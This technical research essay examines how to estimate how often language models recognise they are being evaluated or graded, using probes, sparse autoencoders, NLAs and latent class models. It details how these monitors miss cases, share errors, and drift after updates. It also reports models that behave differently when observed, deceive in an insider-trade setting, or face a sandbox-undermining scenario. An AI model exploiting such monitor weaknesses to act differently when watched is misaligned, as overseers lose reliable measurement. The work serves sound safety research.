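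Anthropic researchers were similarly unable to use sparse autoencoders to measure grader awareness, a model's recognition that something will grade its work. An NLA had shown this state in many coding transcripts from the training of a version of Claude Mythos 5 other than the final one. The researchers also built probes from pairs of prompts that differed in whether they mentioned grading. Transcripts that the NLA marked as aware generally scored higher on these probes, which supported the NLA finding.

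Their two possible explanations are that the dictionaries lacked the relevant features or that their procedure for interpreting features was inadequate. They think both problems probably arise because grader awareness is made up of simpler concepts, and they suggest choosing more relevant text for training the autoencoders or interpreting their features.

Better labels would help only if the second explanation is right. A probe trained on all the features at once, using transcripts that the other tools had marked as aware or unaware, could tell us more. If the probe could separate the two groups, the dictionary would contain usable information about the state, or about something that goes with it, even if no single feature represented it. The failed measurement is not evidence that grader awareness was rare.

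### Misses that depend on the topic

Absorption tends to happen where a more specific concept always comes with the general one, so the misses are concentrated in particular words or subjects. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes a feature for numbers that stops firing on dates and percentages once these have features of their own. Such a feature would undercount numbers more in financial reports than in recipes. If the feature in our example instead missed a random 30% of cases, every topic's count would be too low by about the same proportion, and comparisons between topics would still be roughly right.

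Suppose a state occurs in 2% of coding transcripts and 2% of ordinary chats. In coding transcripts, a more specific feature has absorbed half the cases, while in chats only a tenth are missing. With equal numbers of cases from each topic, the overall sensitivity is 70%:

| Topic | True prevalence | Sensitivity | Flagged rate | Corrected with 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2% | 50% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
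| Chat | 2% | 90% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The state appears to be much more common in chats, and correcting both figures using the overall sensitivity doesn't remove the difference. More transcripts would only make us more confident in that difference.

The bias could hide the state where it is most common. If a model almost always recognises SWE-bench problems as tests, a feature for SWE-bench could absorb that recognition. A general feature for "this is a test" would then fire less on SWE-bench than on benchmarks the model recognises less often.

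### The activation cut-off

Even with zero as the cut-off, how often a sparse feature is flagged depends partly on how many features the dictionary allows to be active at once. Chanin and colleagues found that dictionaries with few active features tend to have precise features that miss many cases, while those with many active features tend to have less precise features that miss fewer cases. *SynthSAEBench* reproduces this trade-off in artificial data where the true features are known. Two teams using different dictionaries could therefore report different flagged rates for the same state in the same transcripts.

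A higher cut-off removes weak activations, which are hard to tell from noise. But it also turns some partly absorbed cases into misses, because the general feature still fires on them but more weakly than usual.

Some researchers set the cut-off at a high percentile of the feature's activations. If we compute that percentile on the transcripts we are counting, we fix the flagged rate in advance, as with probe scores. Computing it on only the non-zero activations is the same mistake, but harder to notice. If we flag the top tenth of transcripts in which the feature fires, the flagged rate is always a tenth of the firing rate, however strong the activations are.

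We can avoid this problem by taking the percentile from separate transcripts known to lack the state and using that value as a fixed threshold, as we would for a probe.

### Recovering the missed cases

One remedy is to flag a transcript if any of several features fires. Suppose we add four features that together catch another 20% of the cases, and each wrongly flags 0.1% of transcripts. Sensitivity rises from 70% to 90%, but the false positive rate could rise to 0.5%. At a prevalence of 2%, the flagged rate would then be 2.3%, which is too high instead of too low.

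Adding the "short" feature to the S feature is safe because "short" always starts with S, but other extra features may be much less specific. For example, a feature for SWE-bench would also fire when a user asks an ordinary question about the benchmark. Turner, Jermyn and Batson found features that covered some of the missed snippets, such as one that fires close to the word "brain", but they couldn't account for all the clear instances of a concept by combining interpretable features.

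Another remedy is to train a probe on the features, using labelled examples to set the weight of each one. This can work even if no feature has a good name. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that unnamed features, taken together, separated responses that carried out an insider trade from refusals. However, the features that differed most between the two groups included ones for trade-execution code and quantity fields, so they may reflect the content of the responses more than dishonesty.

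A probe on features is not clearly better than a probe on the original activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared the two for detecting deception in a larger Gemma 2 model and found no clear improvement. The main exception was the "harm-pressure" setting, where features improved some probes' scores and seemed to help separate deception from safety-related signals. In *SynthSAEBench*, single features from the best autoencoders reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained on the activations reached 0.97, with a recall of 0.968. If we have enough labels to train a probe on features, we should probably also train one on the activations and compare their errors.

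We can also keep the single feature and measure its sensitivity on labelled transcripts. As with probes, uncertainty about the sensitivity matters little when the state is rare. If the feature detects 70 of 100 known positives, that uncertainty alone gives a standard error of only 0.13 percentage points in a prevalence estimate of 2%. But to compare topics, we need a separate set of positives for each topic, and we must find them without the feature, to avoid verification bias.

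## Estimating prevalence from several imperfect measures

All the corrections so far need some transcripts with trusted labels, which nobody has for evaluation awareness. Epidemiologists have the same problem with infections that no test detects reliably. They often give the same people several imperfect tests, then use the pattern of agreement among the results to estimate the prevalence and each test's error rates together. They call this latent class analysis because nobody observes which class, infected or uninfected, each person belongs to.

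The method uses agreement between detectors whose mistakes are unrelated. If a probe and an NLA both react to the same state, they will flag the same transcripts more often than they would by chance. How much more often depends on how common the state is and how well each instrument detects it.

### Counting the unknowns

Two detectors can produce four patterns on a transcript: both flag it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The shares of transcripts with each pattern add up to 100%, so only three of the shares are independent. But there are five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities.

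In 1980 Hui and Walter proposed applying both tests to a second population with a different prevalence. If the tests have the same error rates in both populations, this adds three frequencies but only one unknown, the second prevalence, which gives six frequencies for six unknowns. Lewis and Torgerson also consider three tests in a single population. These produce eight patterns of results and so seven independent frequencies, which matches the seven unknowns (one prevalence and three pairs of error rates).

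*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the formula for one pattern, a positive result on both tests:

share flagged by both = Se<sub>1</sub> × Se<sub>2</sub> × P + (1 − Sp<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − Sp<sub>2</sub>) × (1 − P)

P is the prevalence, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. This is the equation for the flagged rate with a second detector multiplied in. The other patterns follow by swapping a detector's chance of flagging for its chance of staying quiet. With three detectors, the share that the first two flag and the third does not is:

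P × Se<sub>1</sub> × Se<sub>2</sub> × (1 − Se<sub>3</sub>) + (1 − P) × (1 − Sp<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − Sp<sub>2</sub>) × Sp<sub>3</sub>

The likelihood of a whole collection is the product of the probabilities of the patterns its transcripts show. We then either search numerically for the prevalence and error rates that maximize this product, or combine it with priors in a Bayesian model.

### A small example with three detectors

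Suppose we apply a probe, an NLA and a follow-up question ("was that a test?") to 10,000 transcripts. In these invented data, 1,000 transcripts have the state. The three detectors have sensitivities of 80%, 60% and 50%, and false positive rates of 10%, 10% and 20%. We would see only the fourth column of this table:

| Probe | NLA | Question | Transcripts | With the state | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
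| flag | flag | flag | 258 | 240 | 18 |
| flag | flag | no | 312 | 240 | 72 |
| flag | no | flag | 322 | 160 | 162 |
| flag | no | no | 808 | 160 | 648 |
| no | flag | flag | 222 | 60 | 162 |
| no | flag | no | 708 | 60 | 648 |
| no | no | flag | 1,498 | 40 | 1,458 |
| no | no | no | 5,872 | 40 | 5,832 |

The probe flags 17% of transcripts and the NLA 15%. If they had nothing in common, both would flag 17% × 15%, or 2.55%. They actually share 570 flags, or 5.70%, an excess of 3.15 points. When errors are independent, the excess has a simple form:

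excess = P × (1 − P) × slope<sub>1</sub> × slope<sub>2</sub>

A detector's slope is again its sensitivity minus its false positive rate. The excess is 1.89 points for the probe and the question, and 1.35 points for the NLA and the question. Multiplying the probe's two excesses and dividing by the third cancels the other slopes, so P × (1 − P) × (probe's slope)² = 0.0315 × 0.0189 / 0.0135 = 0.0441.

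Each candidate prevalence therefore implies a slope for the probe. At a prevalence of 10%, the slope is 0.70, so a flagged rate of 17% requires a false positive rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 80%. At 20%, the slope is 0.525, the false positive rate is 6.5% and the sensitivity is 59%. When we do the same for the other detectors, both prevalences reproduce every flagged rate and every pairwise overlap exactly.

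Only the number of transcripts flagged by all three can decide between them. A prevalence of 10% predicts 258 such transcripts, 15% predicts 238, and 20% predicts 225. We observed 258, so the estimate is 10%. (A prevalence of 90% also fits, with all the labels swapped, but then every detector would flag transcripts without the state more often than those with it.)

A difference of 33 transcripts in 10,000 therefore separates a prevalence of 10% from one of 20%. The standard error of the estimate is about 1.5 percentage points, roughly what we would get from 400 correct hand labels. With 500 transcripts, it would be more than six points, and the estimate would be of little use.

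### When two detectors make the same mistake

The calculation assumes conditional independence. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains this to mean that, once we know an animal's true status, one test's result doesn't help us predict the other's. Lewis and Torgerson consider this assumption reasonable only for tests based on different biology, such as examining tissue for damage and detecting a microbe's DNA. Two antibody tests are likely to give wrong results for the same animals.

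Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, describe how several tests for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, can be wrong about the same person. Some people without worms have blood in their urine for another reason, which can mislead more than one test. Others have infections so light that several tests miss them. Both problems have counterparts in transcripts. A conversation about designing evaluations can put test-related content into the activations, where a probe and an NLA will both find it. A faint suspicion may leave too small a trace for either to detect.

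Let us change one thing in the example. The probe and the NLA keep their false positive rates of 10%, but half of their false alarms now fall on the same transcripts, so both wrongly flag 5% of the transcripts without the state instead of 1%. The question's errors remain independent. If we fit the same model as before, we get:

| Quantity | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 19% |
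| Probe's sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Probe's false positive rate | 10% | 2% |
| NLA's sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| NLA's false positive rate | 10% | 4% |
| Question's sensitivity | 50% | 36% |
| Question's false positive rate | 20% | 20% |

The model counts the shared false alarms as real cases. This nearly doubles the estimated prevalence and makes the probe and the NLA look far more specific than they are. It also makes the question look less sensitive than it is, because the question doesn't flag most of those false alarms. We can't detect the error from the output, because seven unknowns can reproduce seven frequencies exactly.

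Shared misses lower the estimated prevalence instead. If false alarms are independent but the NLA misses nine in ten of the cases that the probe misses, the estimated prevalence is 7.8% and the probe's estimated sensitivity is 100%. Lewis and Torgerson cite a real comparison with this pattern, in which 666 observations had results from three imperfect tests and a gold standard. The latent class model estimated a prevalence of 42%, compared with 54% by the gold standard, and overestimated the tests' accuracy.

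The argument that probes and NLAs share errors is based on how they work and on an analogy with medical tests. Measuring the overlap directly would require labelled transcripts, which we lack. But there is less reason to assume independent errors for two instruments that read the same activations than for two antibody tests, which may bind to different molecules.

### Letting errors depend on each other

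The simplest repair adds a covariance, a number for how much more often two detectors flag the same transcripts than independence allows. Among transcripts with the state, this gives:

share flagged by both = Se<sub>1</sub> × Se<sub>2</sub> + covariance

Two detectors' results can also covary among transcripts without the state, and this covariance can differ from the one among transcripts with it. Lewis and Torgerson point out that estimating each covariance uses one frequency. Three detectors form three pairs in each group, so there can be six covariances, but the basic model already uses all seven frequencies. We therefore need more detectors or populations, or an assumption such as that one detector never gives a false positive.

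In an example from Lewis and Torgerson, 200 subjects each take three tests, 44% test positive on average, and the third test is assumed to have perfect specificity. Adding a covariance term for the second and third tests among the infected raises the estimated prevalence from 18.3% to 36.2%. Lewis and Torgerson advise fitting several dependence structures and keeping the one the data support best.

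Koukounari and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the data can show which model is right. They compare the basic model with two that allow dependence between tests. The random-effects model gives each subject a hidden quantity, separate from disease status, that makes all the tests more or less likely to be positive. Transcript length might be such a quantity, since a longer transcript gives every detector more chances to fire. The finite-mixture model assumes that some subjects are so clearly healthy or ill that every test classifies them correctly, and that the tests err independently on the rest. Both models add only one or two unknowns because each assumes a particular form of dependence.

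A simulation applied five tests to 250 people with a true prevalence of 8%. When a random-effects model generated the data, fitting the same model without true labels estimated prevalence at 12.3% in one run and 37.5% in another. Measures of fit were little help in identifying which model had generated the data. Earlier work had found the two kinds of dependence hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests.

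Adding true labels reduced bias more than choosing a better model did. With true labels for 20% of the subjects, the estimated sensitivities were much less biased, though the bias still reached 0.1 in the small samples. With labels for half the subjects, the estimated specificities had little bias, whichever model the researchers fitted.

Without labels, we can still show how much the estimate depends on the covariance we assume. In the example with shared false alarms, an assumed covariance of zero gives a prevalence of 19%, a covariance of 2 percentage points gives 15%, and the true covariance of 4 points gives 10%. All three fit the eight counts exactly, so the data support a range of 10% to 19%, depending on how many false alarms the probe and the NLA share.

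### Finding a second population

The Hui–Walter design uses a second population instead of a third detector, and safety researchers have two obvious populations, test transcripts and deployment transcripts. Prevalence must differ between the two, because otherwise both show the same mix of detector results and the second adds no information. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test* planned to compare livestock in abattoirs with live animals in the field, but the observed prevalence was similar in both, so it merged the two groups and relied on prior information about the tests instead.

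For evaluation awareness, the prevalences probably differ a lot, but the other requirement, equal error rates, is a problem. Suppose the state never occurs in deployment, where a probe and an NLA each have a false positive rate of 1%. In test transcripts the prevalence is 30%, but there are more near misses, so each false positive rate is 10%. The probe's sensitivity is 80%, the NLA's is 60%, and their errors are independent. The Hui–Walter model again fits perfectly, but it applies the false positive rates from deployment to the test transcripts, counts the extra false positives as cases, and gives a prevalence of 49% instead of 30%.

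Comparing more and less suspicious test scenarios wouldn't solve this, because whatever changes the prevalence here tends to change the error rates too. A scenario full of sandboxes and hidden instructions probably makes more models suspect a test, which is the difference in prevalence we want. But it also contains more of the words that set off false alarms, and the suspicions it provokes are likely to be stronger and easier to detect.

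### Three measures of awareness in Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, includes the kind of comparison that a latent class model would need. Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in three ways across its automated audit and compared the results with real internal Claude Code sessions.

For the first measure, the researchers built three difference-of-means probes. The first used a single pair of sentences, one describing the assistant as being tested in a simulated conversation and the other describing it simply as having a conversation. The second contrasted prompts saying that someone monitors the outputs with prompts saying that nobody does. The third contrasted an agent that behaves differently under observation with an unobserved agent. The researchers sampled 300 tokens per transcript from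 the model's reasoning, responses and tool calls, and took the highest score on each probe. They then expressed each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the average for deployment sessions, and averaged the three.

The NLA described the same 300 activations, and a grader marked whether each description showed awareness. The measure was the percentage of tokens marked as showing awareness, not whether any token was. For the third measure, the researchers added a turn to the end of each transcript asking Mythos 5 how likely it was, from 0 to 1, that the transcript was a synthetic evaluation, and averaged three answers. They warn that this may overestimate awareness, since the question itself can make the model suspicious.

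As a check, they also recorded whether the model spontaneously mentioned a suspicion, which they regard as an underestimate of its awareness.

All three measures distinguished the audits from deployment. They also rose with suspiciousness, which Claude Mythos Preview rated from 1 to 10 for every scenario. A request to explain the research on money and happiness got a 1. A scenario in which the model finds a note from an earlier copy of itself about undermining its sandbox got a 9 or 10. Spontaneous mentions became more common as the suspiciousness rating increased.

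This is some evidence that the measures track something real, as Anthropic argues. It is weaker evidence that they track the model's belief, because a detector that reacted only to suspicious wording would pass the same test.

The measures agreed much less about individual transcripts. Across the audit, correlations between pairs of measures were positive but small. A probe and an NLA had also agreed only weakly in Mythos Preview. The disagreement was largest for audits built from real Claude Code sessions, which had about the same probe scores as the real sessions but markedly higher NLA scores and follow-up ratings. For each scenario, the researchers calculated the chance that one of its conversations would outscore a random deployment session. The NLA clearly separated many scenarios from deployment that the probes did not, while few scenarios showed the reverse.

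So the probe and the NLA evidently don't share all their errors, though they may share some, even though they read the same activations. Part of the disagreement could also come from how each pools its 300 readings. If a model represents "this is a test" only once in a long transcript, the probe's maximum could be high and the NLA's percentage of aware tokens low, even if both are accurate.

### Several kinds of awareness, or noisy instruments

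Anthropic offers two possible explanations for the small correlations. The model may have several kinds of evaluation awareness, with each measure capturing a different one, or some or all of the measures may be noisy or biased.

Small correlations are compatible with either, and with a third possibility. Each of these invented cases has two yes/no detectors:

| Case | Prevalence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
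| Two flawless detectors of different states, which occur together in 8% of transcripts | 20% for each state | 0.25 |
| The probe and the NLA from the first example, with independent errors | 10% | 0.23 |
| Two good detectors of one state (90% sensitivity, 10% false positives) | 95% | 0.25 |

In the last case the detectors are good, but their correlation is low because nearly every transcript has the state, which leaves little variation to detect. At a prevalence of 50%, the same detectors would have a correlation of 0.64. Anthropic calculated its correlations only across audit transcripts, where all three measures gave high rates of awareness, so high prevalence may partly explain why those correlations were low. It can't be the full explanation, because it doesn't explain why the measures disagree most about audits built from real sessions.

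A latent class model applied to these data would first need a threshold for each measure, because all three are continuous scores. Three yes/no measures in two populations, audits and deployment, would give 14 independent frequencies, and the simplest model would have eight unknowns. That leaves six frequencies for testing whether the model fits. A poor fit would mean that at least one assumption is false, but we couldn't tell which, because two kinds of awareness, shared errors, and error rates that differ between audits and deployment can all affect the counts in similar ways.

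The latent class model assumes that one state lies behind all the measures, but even a good fit wouldn't show what that state is. *Evaluation of Two PCR Tests for Coxiella burnetii Detection in Dairy Cattle* combines a test for bacteria in a farm's milk with a test for bacteria in its dust. Cows shedding bacteria and a contaminated barn are related but different conditions, and the latent class model combines them into a single status for the herd. With the three awareness measures, the latent class would be whatever makes them agree. That could be the AI model's suspicion that someone is testing its conduct, its recognition of a familiar kind of task, or just the artificial look of the transcript, which would influence the follow-up answer even if the AI model had suspected nothing while it worked. Lewis and Torgerson point out that unless researchers define the disease status first, a latent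 class model will still run but its estimates will have no biological meaning.

The spontaneous mentions could serve as partial labels, which is close to what Koukounari and colleagues advise. A transcript in which the model writes that it suspects a test almost certainly has the state. But the suspicions it writes down are likely to be the strongest ones, so these labels would make every detector look more sensitive than it is. The detectors' false positive rates would remain as uncertain as before, because a transcript without a mention may still have the state.

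Later system cards provide less usable data. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave an NLA to an AI investigator that looked for hidden motives, but mostly in transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the results can't support a prevalence estimate. For Mythos 5.2, the headline figure is based on a single score. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, which requires signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. This state is narrower than the one the three earlier measures were meant to detect, and a single yes/no measure gives only one observed frequency from which to estimate three unknowns.

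## Comparing rates across conditions and model versions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the NLA's figures only to compare evaluations or conditions. Such a comparison can be right even when both figures are wrong, provided they are wrong in the same way. That is a strong assumption when we compare benchmarks with ordinary use, or one version of a model with the next.

### When the error rates are equal

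If a detector has the same sensitivity and specificity in two conditions, its false positive rate cancels when we subtract one flagged rate from the other:

difference in flagged rates = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × difference in prevalence

The slope in brackets is positive for any usable detector, so the condition with the higher flagged rate also has the higher prevalence, apart from sampling error. The slope can't exceed 1, so the true difference is at least as large as the observed one. We can't tell how much larger without knowing the slope.

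Ratios of flagged rates are less reliable. In the first worked example, prevalence differed tenfold, from 1% to 10%, but the flagged rates differed only by a factor of 3.5, because false positives added nearly the same amount to both. If the flagged rate doubles, prevalence has more than doubled, unless the detector has no false positives.

We can compare two differences by their ratio, because the slope cancels. If more realistic prompts lower the flagged rate by 6 points on one evaluation and by 3 on another, they lower the prevalence by twice as much on the first, provided the probe's error rates are the same across both evaluations and both sets of prompts.

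The difference between two prevalence estimates can also be more precise than either estimate. The probe in the earlier worked example detected 80 of 100 known positives and wrongly flagged 10 of 500 known negatives. If it flags 5% of 10,000 transcripts in one condition and 9% of 10,000 in another, the corrected prevalences are 3.8% and 9.0%, with standard errors of 0.84 and 0.94 points. The difference of 5.1 points has a standard error of only 0.53, because an error in the estimated false positive rate shifts both prevalences by about the same amount.

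### When one kind of text causes more false alarms

Suppose the state occurs in 1% of transcripts both in deployment and in a collection of benchmark-like text, and a probe catches 80% of the cases in each. The probe wrongly flags 1% of the remaining transcripts in deployment, but 10% in the benchmark-like text, which contains many more near misses. The flagged rates are 1.8% and 10.7%, so the state seems to be six times as common in the benchmark-like text. More transcripts would only make this false result look more certain. If we corrected both rates using the error rates from deployment, we would get 1% and 12%.

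Comparing flag rates can even give the wrong direction for the difference in prevalence. If the prevalence in deployment were 5%, the probe would flag 5.0% of deployment transcripts and still flag 10.7% of the benchmark-like text, where the state is only a fifth as common.

Comparing the NLA's 26% for SWE-bench Verified with its 16% for the test of destructive actions also assumes that its error rates are the same on both evaluations. The controls were consistent with a false positive rate anywhere from 0.5% to 13.7%. If the sensitivity were 80% on both evaluations, but the false positive rate were 13.7% on SWE-bench and 0.5% on the other test, the corrected prevalences would be 18.6% and 19.5%, and the ten-point gap would disappear. There is no evidence showing whether the false positive rates are equal or differ by this much.

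### Probes that track benchmark format

A common way to train a probe for evaluation awareness is to contrast benchmark questions with chat messages, which differ in both layout and purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated these two differences. The study used four kinds of prompt: questions from standard benchmarks, ordinary user messages, user messages that another model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and opening lines from a test of dialogue reasoning. It trained a "standard" probe only on the prompts in the first and last rows of the table below, matched for length. It trained a "paired" probe on all four kinds, so layout no longer revealed the label. Both probes used the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt.

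| Prompts | Standard probe flags | Paired probe flags |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User messages in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Dialogue lines from a test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe flags nearly all messages that look like exams and no others. Rewriting user messages in a formal academic tone while keeping their layout had almost no effect on how often the probe flagged them, so it is responding to the exam template rather than the writing style.

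Such a probe could show a trend in deployment where there is none. If exam-style homework pasted in by students grew from 5% to 15% of all messages at the end of term, the probe's flagged rate would rise from about 5% to 14%, although no one was testing the model in either period.

The paired probe looks much better, but its 100% on dialogue lines is suspicious because a single opening line gives a model little reason to suspect a test. The probe was trained on other lines from the same collection, so it may have learned to recognise the collection. The study also used only one model and doesn't cover probes trained on other contrasts, such as pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a test.

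Its labels also record where a prompt came from, not what the model took it for. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same four kinds of prompt to test how well open models can themselves tell evaluation from deployment. The best model reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Devbunova had probed, scored 0.491, no better than guessing, because it also judged by format and classified the rewritten user messages as evaluations. So when the standard probe flags a rewritten message, it may have correctly detected that the model took the message for an evaluation, even though the message did not come from one.

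Whether those flags are errors therefore depends on how we define the state. Many of them may be correct if we are counting how often the model takes something for a test question, but they are probably false alarms if we are counting how often it suspects that someone is testing its conduct. Neither probe seems suited to the second count, since both flagged 0% of the prompts in two collections of harmful requests that researchers use for safety testing.

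Nayan and colleagues also found evidence that probes are more robust than the models' answers. They reworded questions from a test of whether a model knows it is under its developers' oversight. One model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every set of rewrites. This is good evidence that the probe did not depend on exact wording, but weaker evidence about format, because the rewrites, unlike Devbunova's prompts, did not separate layout from purpose.

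Their results also suggest that how models rank on evaluation awareness may depend on the measure used. Across the models they tested, a model's ability to tell evaluation transcripts from deployment transcripts was uncorrelated with how well a probe could read the distinction from its activations (rank correlation −0.11). Only one of the 15 correlations between their six measures was statistically significant.

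### What steering and realistic prompts rule out

Two of the experiments mentioned earlier, steering the model and rewriting its prompts, bear on whether the NLA's flags could also be mostly a response to format. To steer the model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtracted its activations on a matched control prompt from its activations on a prompt saying that it was being tested. They added this difference to the activations at every layer while the model worked on six evaluations, and the NLA's flagged rate rose on all six. When they subtracted the difference instead, the rate fell on all six, including evaluations on which the model never mentioned a test.

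The prompts were identical with and without this steering, so their format can't explain the change. But the researchers added the vector to the same activations that the NLA reads, so the NLA may have described the added vector whether or not the model came to believe anything. The experiment shows that the NLA responds to a direction associated with testing, but not that this direction accounts for the natural differences between evaluations.

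The rewriting experiment changed the text while preserving the task, and did not edit the activations directly. For example, it turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The flagged rate never rose, though several of the differences were within the noise.

Where the rate fell, subject matter can't fully explain the drop, because the chemistry stayed the same. Format still could, because the rewriting removed the exam layout along with the reasons to suspect a test. A detector that responded only to layout would also flag fewer of the rewritten prompts.

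Each experiment covers part of what the other misses, but neither measures the NLA's false positive rate on benchmark-like text from real users. The closest test is a control using real traffic flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts, which can resemble the scenarios in alignment evaluations. The NLA's flagged rate was also low on this traffic. This makes it less likely that alarming content alone explains the flags on alignment tests, but it doesn't help with SWE-bench. Running the NLA on user requests rewritten in benchmark format, as Devbunova did with probes, would address this gap directly.

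Comparing rates is therefore safest when the text stays the same and only one other thing changes. It is much less safe between a benchmark and deployment, the comparison people most want to make.

### When the model changes

A probe can make different mistakes on a new model version even when the transcripts are the same, because its direction and threshold were fitted to the old version's activations. Further training can change the direction along which the model represents the state, or shift all the activations along that direction.

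Suppose a state has a prevalence of 10% and a probe has a false positive rate of 1%. If a model update lowers the probe's sensitivity from 80% to 60%, the flagged rate falls from 8.9% to 6.9% even though the state is as common as before. If the flagged rate instead stays at 8.9% after the update, the prevalence has risen to 13.4%. When the state is something like deception, this loss of sensitivity makes the updated model look safer than it is.

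In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how often updates damage a probe. Duan trained probes for four properties of prompts on two open models, then applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of 840 tests. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43% of tests, and the same fine-tuning on a quantized model did so in 54%.

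The damage also varied by property. Across all the updates, probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of tests, while probes that separate dangerous requests from harmless look-alikes lost that much in only 8%. We therefore can't infer that one probe still works after an update because another does.

Sensitivity at a strict threshold often fell further than AUROC. For probes that detect high-stakes conversations, the median loss was 0.014 in AUROC but 11.7 percentage points in sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate. A sensitivity loss that large matters for a prevalence estimate, and anyone who checked only AUROC would probably overlook it.

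Reinforcement learning can also make an existing probe less accurate. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it was trained with rewards for good code. Their prompts listed several names, each with a task, and then asked for the task that belonged to one of them. A probe fitted before this training identified the right task from the activations with an accuracy of 0.864. By the end of training, the same probe's accuracy was 0.714, while a probe refitted to the new activations reached 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the lost accuracy. The rest may have been lost because the model represented the pairing of names and tasks less clearly, or only because a linear probe could no longer read it as well. The study tested memory rather than a safety-relevant state, so the loss of accuracy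 could be larger or smaller for a probe of evaluation awareness.

Dingeto found a much faster decline in small models, where probes fell to nearly chance performance within 1,500 further training steps. The activations still contained the information the probes needed. He recorded activations from both versions of each model on the same texts, fitted a linear map, with an offset, from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the result. This restored the probe's performance in all nine cases without any labels. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance, so training had also stretched or shifted the activations.

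Duan used a similar map, and it repaired all 111 probes that needed repair in a follow-up test. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose back above 0.70. That standard may be good enough for monitoring, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe has regained its old sensitivity and false positive rate.

### Drift or a real change?

Sometimes a frozen probe's score falls because the state itself has changed. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for true statements on an unmodified Qwen3-14B, then fine-tuned the model on invented documents to give it particular beliefs. The frozen probes' AUROC for telling real things from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65. When they instead trained the model's earlier, pre-trained version and added the resulting weight change to the finished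 model, it fell only to 0.75.

This looks like drift, but the model had also become worse at telling fact from fiction. After the direct fine-tuning, it gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. So some of the probes' apparent errors may be accurate readings of a model that had confused fact with fiction. We can't separate the two explanations with a frozen probe alone.

### Transfer to related and unrelated models

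A probe can keep working even after the model has been heavily retrained. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models, which had not yet had any chat or safety training. Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model, the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on 800,000 samples of a stronger model's output. Distillation turned the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts by 31 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.011 on prompts like those in the training set. In the chat models, the direction turned by 17 to 34 degrees and AUROC changed by at most 0.027. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC, so comparing directions cannot replace testing the probe.

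Some probes work across model families. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, fed 600 neutral sentences to pairs of models, found the rotation that best matched the two sets of activations, and used it to transfer a probe from one model to the other. They tested 30 pairings of six models from four developers. For three properties of the prompt, the transferred probes' margin above chance AUROC was 94% to 99.5% of the margin achieved by a probe trained on the second model.

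Alpman and Altun were less successful with sycophancy, which they defined as a model changing its answer to agree with the user. For logistic regression probes, AUROC fell from 0.82 on the model they were trained on to 0.62 after transfer. For difference-of-means probes, it fell from 0.78 to 0.71, and Alpman and Altun attribute about 31% of that drop to the models behaving differently on the same prompts.

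Most of the evidence that probes transfer well between models comes from properties like whether a request seeks help with a crime, where the label is the same whichever model reads it. Whether a transcript makes a model suspect a test depends on the model, so a label from one model may not apply to another. The evidence therefore probably makes transfer look easier than it would be for evaluation awareness.

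### Why a stable AUROC is not enough

As Shire and Kim's tests showed, an update can raise a probe's false positive rate while its AUROC hardly moves. The table shows how far the flagged rate can move if an update shifts every score by the same amount. It uses the probe from the first worked example, with bell-shaped scores and a constant prevalence of 1%:

| Shift, in standard deviations | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flagged rate |
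|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.98 | 63% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| none | 0.98 | 80% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| +0.5 | 0.98 | 91% | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| +1 | 0.98 | 97% | 14.6% | 15.4% |

The probe separates the two groups equally well in every row, but the flagged rate varies by a factor of 13.

At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless on the base models. On the newer, distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68% of the same prompts at the same threshold, although their AUROC on that prompt set had changed by no more than 0.042. If we had compared only the flagged rates, we might have wrongly concluded that the newer models receive more dangerous requests.

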